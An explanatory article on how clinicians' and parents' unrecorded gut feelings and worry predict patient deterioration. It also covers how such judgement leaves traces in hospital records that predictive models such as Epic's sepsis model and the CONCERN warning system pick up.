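A nurse can record everything she measures and still leave out what worried her. For example, the records of two patients may both show a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 110. That is normal for one patient, but the other's pressure is usually 160, and the drop may mean she is bleeding or has a serious infection.

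Write $b$ for a patient's usual pressure and $x$ for today's reading. The expert responds to the change

$$d = x - b$$

which is 0 for the first patient and −50 for the second. If the record holds only $x$, then $b$ is an unrecorded input, and no model can separate the two patients on blood pressure alone. The baseline may be in the nurse's memory, or the patient's, and stored nowhere.

If the file goes back far enough, though, a machine can work out $b$ for itself by averaging earlier readings. Suppose that a healthy person's pressure varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $s$, and that the file has $n$ independent readings from days when the patient was well. The gap between a new reading and that average then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

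$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

If $s$ is 10, this comes to about 14 with one earlier reading and 11 with four, and it approaches 10 as the number grows, so most of the benefit comes from the first few readings. A fall of 50 stands out even against a single earlier reading, but a fall of 20 remains doubtful however many there are, because it is only twice the ordinary variation.

Blood counts are a good case for this approach. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, which *Nature* later published, studied the complete blood count, the most common test at routine check-ups. They found that each healthy adult's results fluctuate around personal setpoints that stay stable over time. The typical adult's nine setpoints, taken together, differ distinguishably from those of 98 percent of other people. (In a town of 10,000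 healthy adults, that still leaves about 200 who look much the same.)

For numbers such as blood counts, a patient's record may provide a better baseline than an expert's memory. Doctors usually compare a blood count with one normal range for everybody. A man's haemoglobin may fall by almost a fifth, from 170 to 140 grams per litre, and still be inside that range, so the laboratory doesn't flag it. A machine with his earlier results could flag the drop even if nobody on the ward had met him before, when even the most experienced nurse would have no memory of him to rely on.

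The calculation depends on readings from days when the patient was well. People mostly see doctors when something is wrong, so a baseline taken from hospital visits may reflect the patient's usual state when ill. Treatment can also change the baseline. If the woman with a pressure of 160 started a new tablet last month, some of the drop in her blood pressure is what her doctor wanted.

Records mostly lack a baseline for a patient's manner, mood and gait, even though there is evidence that changes in a patient's usual state can warn of illness. Nobody measures how talkative a man is on an ordinary day. "Walks unaided" in an old note fits both a brisk walker and one who shuffles, so a reader can't use it to tell that a brisk walker has begun to shuffle. Mood is a partial exception for patients who repeatedly fill in the same depression questionnaire. A phone may hold years of data on how fast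 its owner walks, but the hospital seldom has it. In practice, the people who know the patient hold these baselines. A daughter can compare him with how he has been for decades, but a ward nurse may have known him only since admission, when he was already ill.

### What a better form would fix

A better form would prevent the loss of facts that somebody already knows, can state briefly and has no reason to hide. Examples are the patient's usual blood pressure, if the file lacks old readings, and a daughter's remark that her father isn't making sense. Software can record that an oxygen reading was skipped, and why, instead of storing a 0.

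Even these improvements take time that a nurse could spend with the patient in the next bed. If the software requires an answer, a busy nurse will tick "no change" for a man she has barely looked at. His file will then show the same tick as that of a patient she has watched carefully all morning.

A form does much less to reduce fear, because a more detailed record gives a hostile reader more to use. Staff who worry about lawsuits or managers may write more while revealing less. Fixing this would require changing who can use the file against them. A form also can't capture what the expert didn't notice she was responding to, or what seemed too ordinary to mention, like most of the daily work of Orr's technicians.

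The obvious repair on the invented ward is to add a box for "not their usual self". If the nurse filled it in honestly for every patient, the record would contain $u$, and a model could predict exactly which patients she would escalate, though it still wouldn't learn what she had seen. If she ticked the box only to justify a call to the doctor that she had already decided to make, she would be recording the same action twice. A model could then predict her calls perfectly from the box, but it would be no use for a patient she hadn't yet made up her mind about.

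## What gut feeling, worry and change from a patient's usual state predict

Some researchers have asked doctors, nurses or parents to write down whether something seemed wrong, then checked which patients turned out to be seriously ill. This lets anyone compare impressions that normally go unrecorded with what happened to the patients.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a gut feeling is the share of seriously ill patients who prompt it, divided by the share of other patients who prompt it. A ratio of 1 means the feeling carries no information. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of serious illness before taking the feeling into account gives the odds after.

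Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, provide an example from Belgium. Doctors examined 3,369 children and judged them not seriously ill, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The odds were therefore 6 to 3,363. A gut feeling that something was wrong had a likelihood ratio of 25.5, and

$$\frac{6}{3363} \times 25.5 \approx \frac{2}{44}$$

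A serious infection was much more likely when a doctor had the feeling about one of these children. But such infections are so rare that the feeling was still wrong 44 times out of 46, so the chance of a serious infection was about 4 percent.

### Family doctors

Doctors can mean different things by a gut feeling. For *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009) held four group discussions with 28 Dutch family doctors. The moderator avoided the phrase "gut feeling", but every group soon brought it up. The doctors described two kinds. A *sense of alarm* is a feeling, without objective grounds, that something is wrong and that the doctor needs to act before harm results. A *sense of reassurance* is feeling sure about the outlook and the treatment, even without a diagnosis.

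Both feelings come from comparing how the patient seems with what the doctor would expect from the disease or from that particular patient. One doctor said that patients usually come in and sing the same song, and that you sit up when the song changes. Another suspected something was wrong with a patient who had a tight chest but otherwise seemed very well. The patient turned out to have had a heart attack. After that, the doctor said, it wouldn't matter if the next four patients referred had nothing wrong with them. Stories like this help explain why doctors trust the feeling, but finding out whether they should requires counting the false alarms as well.

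Van den Bruel and colleagues studied 3,890 children with acute illnesses. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded separately whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and whether the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Among the children whose history and examination did not suggest a serious illness, acting on the gut feeling could have caught two of the six missed infections, but with 44 false alarms. Because the result depends on two children, the likelihood ratio is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 82).

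Doctors who had the feeling didn't always act on it. Of the 21 children in the whole study who went into hospital with serious infections, doctors had not referred nine at the first visit. In four of those nine, the doctor had felt that something was wrong. A log of referrals would show nothing unusual about these four visits.

The odds of a doctor having a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when the parents were concerned that this illness was different from earlier ones. Whether the child was laughing also mattered, but the child's temperature made no difference. The features on the form explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so the rest must have come from cues that the form left out, or from chance.

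A larger English study was much less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling in 20 percent of cases. Of the children in those cases, 1.8 percent went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7 percent of the others. The *odds ratio*, which is the odds of going into hospital in the first group divided by the odds in the second, was 2.47.

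But the clinicians had also written down signs such as wheezing, or skin pulling in around the ribs with each breath. When the odds ratio was *adjusted* to compare patients who were alike in these signs and a few other factors, it fell to 1.11 (0.65 to 1.89), so there was no clear evidence that the feeling added anything.

The form also predicted the feeling fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. (The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.) In this study, most of what prompted the feeling seems to have been in the record, whether or not the clinicians could have stated their rule. Yet they prescribed antibiotics to 82 percent of the children who prompted the feeling and to 26 percent of the rest. An algorithm that copied their prescriptions would learn to act on the feeling too, whether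 or not it was worth acting on.

Gut feeling was also of limited value in a hospital emergency department in Riga. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. The likelihood ratio for serious infection when a doctor felt alarmed was 3.1 overall, 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees. Half of the trainees' alarms were false, against 5 of the paediatricians' 14, although with so few children the difference could be due to chance. In 21 of the 23 children they were rightly alarmed about, the doctors had noted at least one standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. Reassurance was a more reliable guide, as 44 of the 46 children the doctors felt reassured about had no serious infection.

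### Cancer

Cancer is harder for a family doctor to recognise, because it is rare and its early symptoms are often vague. In *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and combined four studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times higher when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling (2.26 to 7.94). But across the four studies, 249 of the 448 patients found to have cancer had not prompted one.

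Several of the cues were changes from a patient's usual state, such as sitting or speaking differently or coming in more often. One doctor described patients who walk through the door a "magnolia colour" and added that you have to know the patient to see it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues note that such cues are still poorly recorded, so researchers can't study them directly. Some doctors left their gut feelings out of referral letters. Specialists had turned down earlier referrals that mentioned gut feelings for lack of evidence, and some of those patients later turned out to have cancer.

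Doctors also investigate patients more often when they have a gut feeling about them. In a Norwegian study in the review, they investigated about 90 percent of those patients and 31 percent of the others. Some cancers in the second group may therefore have gone undetected during the study, which would make gut feeling look more accurate than it was.

Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish family doctors about 1,487 patients, each with a new complaint. The doctors had a sense of reassurance in 75 percent of consultations and a sense of alarm in 22 percent. Within two months, about 12 percent of the patients who had caused alarm had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease, and alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Only nine of the 116 diagnoses after six months were cancer, so the study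 mostly tests how well alarm predicts other serious diseases.

The Spanish doctors felt alarm equally often about patients they already knew and patients they didn't. If knowing a patient's usual state helps, the doctors should have been right more often about the patients they knew, but Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues don't report whether this was so. The doctors felt alarm more often when the consultation wasn't in their native language (30 percent against 20 percent). The patients in those consultations may have differed in other ways, but some of the alarm probably came from the difficulty of the conversation rather than from the patient's illness.

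### Nurses

Hospitals have rapid response teams that come to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse, and many let a nurse call the team just because she is worried. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of what prompts this worry and found 37 signs, which they sorted into ten groups. Some are changes from a patient's usual state, such as going quiet or having a facial expression that isn't normal for them. Others, such as fever, an irregular heartbeat and low blood oxygen, are things hospitals measure anyway. Another sign is that a patient needs more and more oxygen to keep the same blood oxygen reading, so a file that held only the readings would make the patient look stable.

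Three of the ten groups appeared in interviews with nurses but not in studies of calls that nurses made out of worry: the patient saying they feel unwell, the nurse's impression of how the patient looks or behaves, and simply knowing that something is wrong. Nurses may wait to call until they have something more concrete, or whoever records the call may write down only the concrete reasons for it.

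*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of nurses' worry at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses on four wards scored their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and again whenever their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant that the patient was getting worse. The scores covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift). On an average day, 0.15 percent of patients got worse and needed a transfer to intensive care. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer in the next 24 hours, which raised the chance to 2.6 percent. A score of 4 had a likelihood ratio of 40.4, but the chance of a transfer was still only 5.8 percent. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives 40.4 for scores of 3 and above.)

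Most patients who get worse never need intensive care, so Romero-Brufau and colleagues also had three people, who didn't know the nurse's score, review the files of the 492 events nurses had flagged. In 77 percent of cases, at least two reviewers agreed that the patient had been getting worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. Because this figure covers only flagged events, it doesn't measure how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

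Two nurses scored the same patient in 611 patient-shifts and agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the patient was getting worse. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because nurses gave the great majority of patients a 0 or a 1, and two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would also agree most of the time.

### Parents

Parents usually know what is normal for their child far better than any clinician does. For *Patients' gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals' decision making*, Stolper, van de Wiel and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 Dutch and Belgian doctors, nurses and desk staff. The interviewees recognised alarm in phrases such as "this is not like my child", and some admitted that they became alarmed themselves. One doctor had referred a baby to a paediatrician because of the parents' worries, and in such a case the file may show only the referral.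 A doctor's gut feeling may therefore be partly a parent's knowledge passed on, which fits the Belgian finding about concerned parents.

Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, describe a much larger test at a hospital in Melbourne. After the first assessment, staff were supposed to ask parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs. Of 73,845 eligible emergency presentations, 24,239 had at least one recorded answer. Staff may have asked more often when a child looked ill. Parents said yes less than 5 percent of the time. Of the children whose parents were worried at any point, 6.9 percent went to intensive care, compared with 1.8 percent of the rest.

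*Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review of the study on the paediatric teaching site Don't Forget the Bubbles, gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 4.04 for intensive care when a parent was worried. After adjustment for age, urgency, abnormal vital signs and other factors, the ratio was 1.72 (1.40 to 2.11). For mechanical ventilation, it fell from 4.60 to 1.85. The "four times more likely" in Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* is the unadjusted figure, and most of it reflects information the hospital already had. Even so, Mills and colleagues report that after adjustment a parent's worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was.

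When a child had both a worried parent and an abnormal vital sign, the worry came first in about 19 percent of cases, typically by seven hours. In the other cases, the parents may have been reacting to a monitor or to what staff had told them. Bernardino Oliva-Fanlo, who led the Spanish study, raises this possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *Parents' intuition helps anticipate the severity of illness in hospitalised children* (2025). He would like to see separate results for parents who spoke up before staff had documented anything abnormal.

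Parents in Riga did much worse when Urbane and colleagues asked them whether their child's illness was different from, or more severe than, earlier ones. The likelihood ratio was only 1.4, compared with the 14.4 that Stolper and colleagues cite for a similar question in Belgian primary care. The Riga parents could fill in the questionnaire up to 48 hours after their child's admission, by which time some probably knew the diagnosis. That should have made their answers look more accurate, so it can't explain the low ratio.

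### Rare alarms and common ones

The explanation is partly arithmetic. A likelihood ratio is the share of ill patients who cause alarm divided by the share of other patients who do, and the first share can't exceed 100 percent. If about 20 percent of patients who turn out to be fine cause alarm, the ratio can't be higher than about 5 (1/0.20), even if every ill patient causes alarm too.

| Who had the impression | False alarms, as a share of patients without the outcome | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Actual likelihood ratio |
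|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian doctors, despite a reassuring assessment | 1.3% | 76 | 25.5 |
| Riga doctors | 16% | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Melbourne parents | 19% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| English clinicians | 20% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Spanish family doctors | 21% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Riga parents | 59% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

(The actual ratios for Melbourne and England follow from the published counts and percentages, with intensive care and hospital admission as the outcomes.)

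The Riga parents caught 83 percent of the serious infections, but most of the parents were worried. Parents who take a child to a hospital emergency department have usually already decided that the illness is out of the ordinary, so asking them about it doesn't distinguish serious infections from other illnesses very well. The Belgian parents had only gone to a family doctor or a community paediatrician. The Mayo nurses, like the Belgian doctors, kept their strongest alarm for a few patients, giving scores of 3 or 4 in fewer than 2 percent of patient-shifts.

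The wording of the question affects how often clinicians report a gut feeling. The Belgian researchers asked about a feeling that something was wrong "even if the clinician was unsure why", and they studied it in children who seemed well on examination. The English clinicians seem to have used the phrase for any child who was noticeably ill. To get closer to the Belgian definition, Turnbull and colleagues looked at 242 children whom the clinician had a gut feeling about but had scored as only mildly ill. The odds ratio for admission was 1.26 (0.38 to 4.13), so they didn't reproduce the Belgian result, and a difference in definitions can't be the whole explanation.

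### Practice and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition, although Kahneman had studied its errors and Klein had studied its successes among people such as firefighters. The situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They warned that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

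By this standard, a ward nurse is in a good position because she watches the same patients for hours and often finds out by her next shift whether she was right to worry. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue similarly that nurses' worry should be informative. A family doctor has a harder time, since only about one in 185 of the children in the Belgian study had a serious infection, and a doctor could go for months without seeing one. With cancer, the doctor may also wait months to find out whether a suspicion was right.

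If feedback makes intuition accurate, intuition should improve with experience wherever the feedback is good. Reviewers confirmed 79 percent of the alarms raised by Mayo nurses with more than a year's experience and 68 percent of those raised by newer nurses. The Riga specialists also did better than the trainees. In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues review, 43 percent of the patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26 percent of those referred by less experienced doctors. This result is a little surprising, given how slowly family doctors learn about cancers.

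In Belgium, however, senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors. Senior doctors had them less often when a child seemed well, and Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that, with experience, they had gradually come to include the same cues in their ordinary assessment. If so, a senior doctor can describe and write down what a junior doctor experiences as a hunch. Turnbull and colleagues emphasise feedback instead, arguing that experience with poor feedback, or none, produces poor intuition.

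Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore explain some of the differences, but they do not predict that the highest likelihood ratio among the doctors' studies would come from family doctors looking for rare infections. That figure depends on two children, so it is weak evidence.

### When worry changes the outcome

All of these studies are hard to interpret because people act on their worry. When a patient's score rose to 4 during a shift, Mayo nurses called a doctor or other clinician in 98 percent of cases, and a rapid response call followed within 24 hours in 63 percent. These calls partly determine who is transferred to intensive care. If a nurse called about a patient who would have recovered anyway, and the patient was transferred as a precaution, the study would count her worry as correct. In Melbourne, a parent's yes was also supposed to trigger the hospital's escalation procedure.

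The bias can also go the other way and make worry look less informative than it is. In the invented ward, "not their usual self" would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.1 for deterioration if nobody ever escalated. When the nurse escalates these patients and treatment prevents three-quarters of their deteriorations, the ratio drops to about 2.7, even though she is just as perceptive. Something similar may have happened in England if antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, although Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

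Researchers could avoid much of the first problem by using outcomes that a phone call is unlikely to cause, such as cardiac arrest or death, but these are too rare to help much. The Mayo study recorded only seven resuscitation calls. In Melbourne, the adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.02, with an interval from 0.18 to 5.81, so the data are consistent with either a strong link to parents' worry or no link.

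### What worry adds to the record

For a machine that learns from records, the important question is how much a nurse's worry adds to what the record already contains, which a likelihood ratio doesn't measure. A nurse who scored patients only from their vital signs could have an excellent likelihood ratio and add nothing. The Mayo nurses' scores had an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.96 for intensive care transfer, depending on how the researchers grouped them. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that this is higher than for most published early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. But those results came from other patients in other hospitals, and the Mayo nurses could see the vital signs too. The researchers accept that their study can't separate intuition from deliberate analysis.

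Adjusted odds ratios come closer, but they depend on how well the researchers adjusted. The Melbourne study classified each vital sign as normal or abnormal, so a child whose pulse is just below the limit and rising counts as normal, as does a child whose pulse has been steady all day. If the first child's parents worry more, the odds ratio for worry partly reflects information that was in the actual readings. The study also did not adjust for long-term illness, which could make both parental worry and intensive care more likely.

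In a fairer test, researchers would build the best model that the full record can support, using exact readings, trends and the patient's earlier values, and then see whether adding worry improved its predictions for new patients. Few studies do anything like this. Romero-Brufau and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which a score for nurses' worry improved on calling criteria based on vital signs, but such criteria are much cruder than a good model. The English study adjusted for an unusually detailed set of symptoms and signs, and gut feeling then added little. However, it didn't record whether parents thought the illness was different, which had mattered a great deal in Belgium.

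Researchers have built impressions into formal rules. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe one that largely rules out serious infection in a child if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child isn't short of breath, has a temperature no higher than 39.5 °C, and is not a one- to two-and-a-half-year-old with diarrhoea. The rule catches 97 percent of serious infections. Anyone can follow the rule, but a computer can apply it only if a doctor has seen the child and recorded whether something felt wrong. Few hospital files include this, so systems such as CONCERN are meant to infer nurses' worry from how nurses use the record.

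## Indirect marks of unrecorded judgement in hospital data

A worried nurse usually acts on her worry before she writes it down, if she ever does. She takes a blood pressure reading that isn't due until the evening, or types a comment beside an oxygen reading. A worried doctor orders a blood test at three in the morning. Hospital software records each action and its time, so a suspicion that nobody wrote down can still leave marks in the record. A model can learn from these marks even though it has no data on what prompted them, such as a patient's grey skin or odd remark.

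On the invented ward, every patient has the same vital signs, so a model can't use them to tell who is at risk. Suppose that, some hours before the nurse decides whether to call a doctor, she makes an extra check on 80 percent of the patients who aren't their usual selves and on 10 percent of the others. If $m = 1$ stands for an extra check, then

$$P(u=1 \mid m=1) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1} \approx 0.73$$

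If nobody escalated care, about 30 percent of the patients with an extra check would deteriorate, compared with about 5 percent of those without one. A model trained on the checks could therefore rank patients it couldn't tell apart without them. But the log doesn't show what prompted each check, so it doesn't distinguish a patient who has gone quiet from one who left her lunch.

### The hour of a blood test

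Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how much such marks can reveal. They tried to predict which of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 would be alive three years later. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared predictions based on the result with predictions based on the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of that kind. Both sets of predictions also used age, sex and race. Among the 210 types for which they could study repeated tests, the result or the timing improved the predictions for 174, and timing did better than the result for 118 of those (68 percent).

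Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4 percent were alive three years later. Patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm did better, with 93.0 percent alive if the count was low and 91.4 percent if it was high. Among patients who had a normal count less than a day after an earlier test, only 78.9 percent survived, presumably because doctors seldom repeat the test that quickly unless they think the patient is ill. For some other tests, such as the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive than patients who hadn't.

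Hospitals routinely take inpatients' blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) points out. A 4 am test may therefore show only that the patient was in hospital, not that a clinician suspected a problem. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. They analysed each type of test separately, so their study doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than the results in a model that used a patient's whole file. For 127 of the 210 tests, timing and result together predicted survival better than either did alone.

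Researchers who ignore these habits can mistake them for biology. The circadian review describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock, but at least part of it came from staff testing the sicker patients more often. Choosing only patients with enough data to study can also skew the sample toward sicker people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, those with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy ones.

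### Predicting from doctors' actions alone

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well models could predict patient outcomes from little more than clinicians' choices. The models used demographic details, information available at admission, and first-day charges from 42.9 million hospital admissions. A charge shows that a doctor ordered a test or a drug, but not what the test found. The models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days.

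These figures were close to those of published models that used the full medical record. *Behind the paper*, an article about the study, adds that its models had about 120 pieces of information per patient, against an average of 217,000 for the full-record models. The article gives the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. A model may learn that a troponin order predicts a diagnosis of heart attack, but doctors mostly order the test when they already suspect one, so the prediction gives them no new information.

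The models trained on all admissions did noticeably worse on heart-attack patients than models trained on heart-attack patients alone. This fits the idea that the general models relied on signs of what doctors had diagnosed, since a diagnosis that all the patients share can't help rank them.

The study can't show how much of the 0.89 came from cues outside the record. Doctors also order treatment for recorded signs such as low blood pressure, so a charge may reflect those measurements as much as a hunch. The full-record models had also been tested on different patients, so the comparison is approximate. The study is more useful as a baseline. If a model with access to every measurement can't predict better than one that has only the doctors' orders, it may give those doctors little new information.

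### Sepsis alerts before and after the first order

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, can kill quickly, so hospitals want to catch it early. The software company Epic sells a model, built into its medical record system, that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the first version of the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can reveal a shortage of oxygen in the tissues) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

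Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 when they used all its scores up to discharge. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only scores from before the first of the four kinds of order. The model's inputs included antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that hospitals with different ways of working had reported benefits for patients.

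Some of the fall occurred because there is less data of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps more than half of the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47 would have happened without any reliance on orders, although the nursing scores may themselves reflect some judgement, which makes the comparison less clear. The researchers also represented each stay by its highest model score before the cut-off. A patient whose doctor acted early had fewer chances to get a high score, which may help explain why the Epic model's AUROC fell below 0.5.

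Other hospitals had similar trouble with the first version. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), the median warning time was 0 minutes.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with much better results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the clinicians' first relevant order. Kamran's finding therefore doesn't apply to the new version, although more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

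Clinicians could see the new version's alerts during that study, and Wong and colleagues warn that the alerts may have changed what clinicians ordered. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction come true. The definition also left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided influencing orders by running the model on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians its alerts. Under the same definition, accuracy didn't fall when they kept only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. The new version seems to detect some signs of illness before clinicians do, but still to benefit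 somewhat from their suspicion.

These figures also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 for the second version using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.72 and 0.83.

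### CONCERN

An alert based on a nurse's suspicion is of little use to that nurse, but it may be news to the doctor, who visits several wards and seldom reads all the nursing notes. CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is an early warning system that uses nurses' record-keeping to alert the whole team to their worry.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how to infer clinicians' judgement from the way they use the record. Developers first look for patterns in that use, then interpret the patterns as signs of what clinicians know or have decided, and finally test whether the patterns predict what happens to patients. The interpretation depends on people who know the work. For example, comments beside oxygen readings were a strong signal,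 and nurses explained that they write these comments when they have to keep turning up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading steady. Breathing rate was another strong signal, and it is the one vital sign that staff still measure by hand in patients who aren't on a ventilator.

The model described in 2021 used these inputs:

- how often nurses recorded heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and how often they added a comment to each
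- whether they took all five measurements together or only one
- whether they gave a drug prescribed for use "as needed", withheld a scheduled drug, or wrote a note
- whether they did each of these things at a common or an uncommon time
- 21 topics in the notes, including chest pain, abnormal mental state and "general concern"
- the month, the day of the week, the hour, and how long the patient had been in hospital

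For vital signs, the model uses the number of entries but not the readings. Rossetti and colleagues, in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025), give the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when ward policy is every six. Another nurse might withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse, usually about 90, is about 60. The withheld dose reflects some of what she knows about the patient's usual state, even if she never writes down the comparison. The note topics are different because a nurse who writes that she is concerned has recorded her worry directly.

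Every hour, CONCERN scores each patient green, yellow or red for the risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), set targets of 2 to 3 percent of patients on red and 20 to 25 percent on yellow. The colour appears beside the patient's name in the list doctors and nurses see when they log in, and they can click on it to see which factors produced it.

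The 2021 framework study tested whether the CONCERN score added anything to vital signs by comparing it with MEWS and NEWS, two standard scores for abnormal vital signs. A *hazard ratio* compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, among patients who haven't yet had it. The events were death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned move to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response team. With all three scores in one model, the hazard ratio for a red CONCERN score against a green one was 6.69, while high scores on MEWS and NEWS had ratios of 1.74 and 1.59. This is good evidence that nurses' behaviour carries information that MEWS and NEWS miss. It is weaker evidence about cues outside the record, for the same reasons as the Mayo nurses' worry scores. Nurses can see trends in the readings that MEWS and NEWS ignore, and their worry helps to cause some of the events, such as rapid response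 calls and transfers.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center, in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, states that the CONCERN tool detected deterioration "nearly two days earlier" than traditional methods. This claim is based on a 42-hour difference calculated by comparing likelihoods. A red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high MEWS or NEWS score was about one 6 hours away. The comparison does not show that CONCERN flagged each patient 42 hours sooner.

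### The CONCERN trial

A randomised trial tested whether showing the score to clinicians helped patients. *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025, and a preprint by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, gives the details. The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States to show the score or to continue as usual. Each of the two health systems took part for a year between 2020 and 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

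| First event during the stay | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |

The hazard of death was 35.6 percent lower with the score. Cardiac arrests and readmissions didn't differ significantly. Stays averaged 157.9 hours with the score and 172.7 without it. The preprint reports this as an 11.2 percent reduction, but the averages and the adjusted ratio printed beside it (0.914) both give 8.6 percent.

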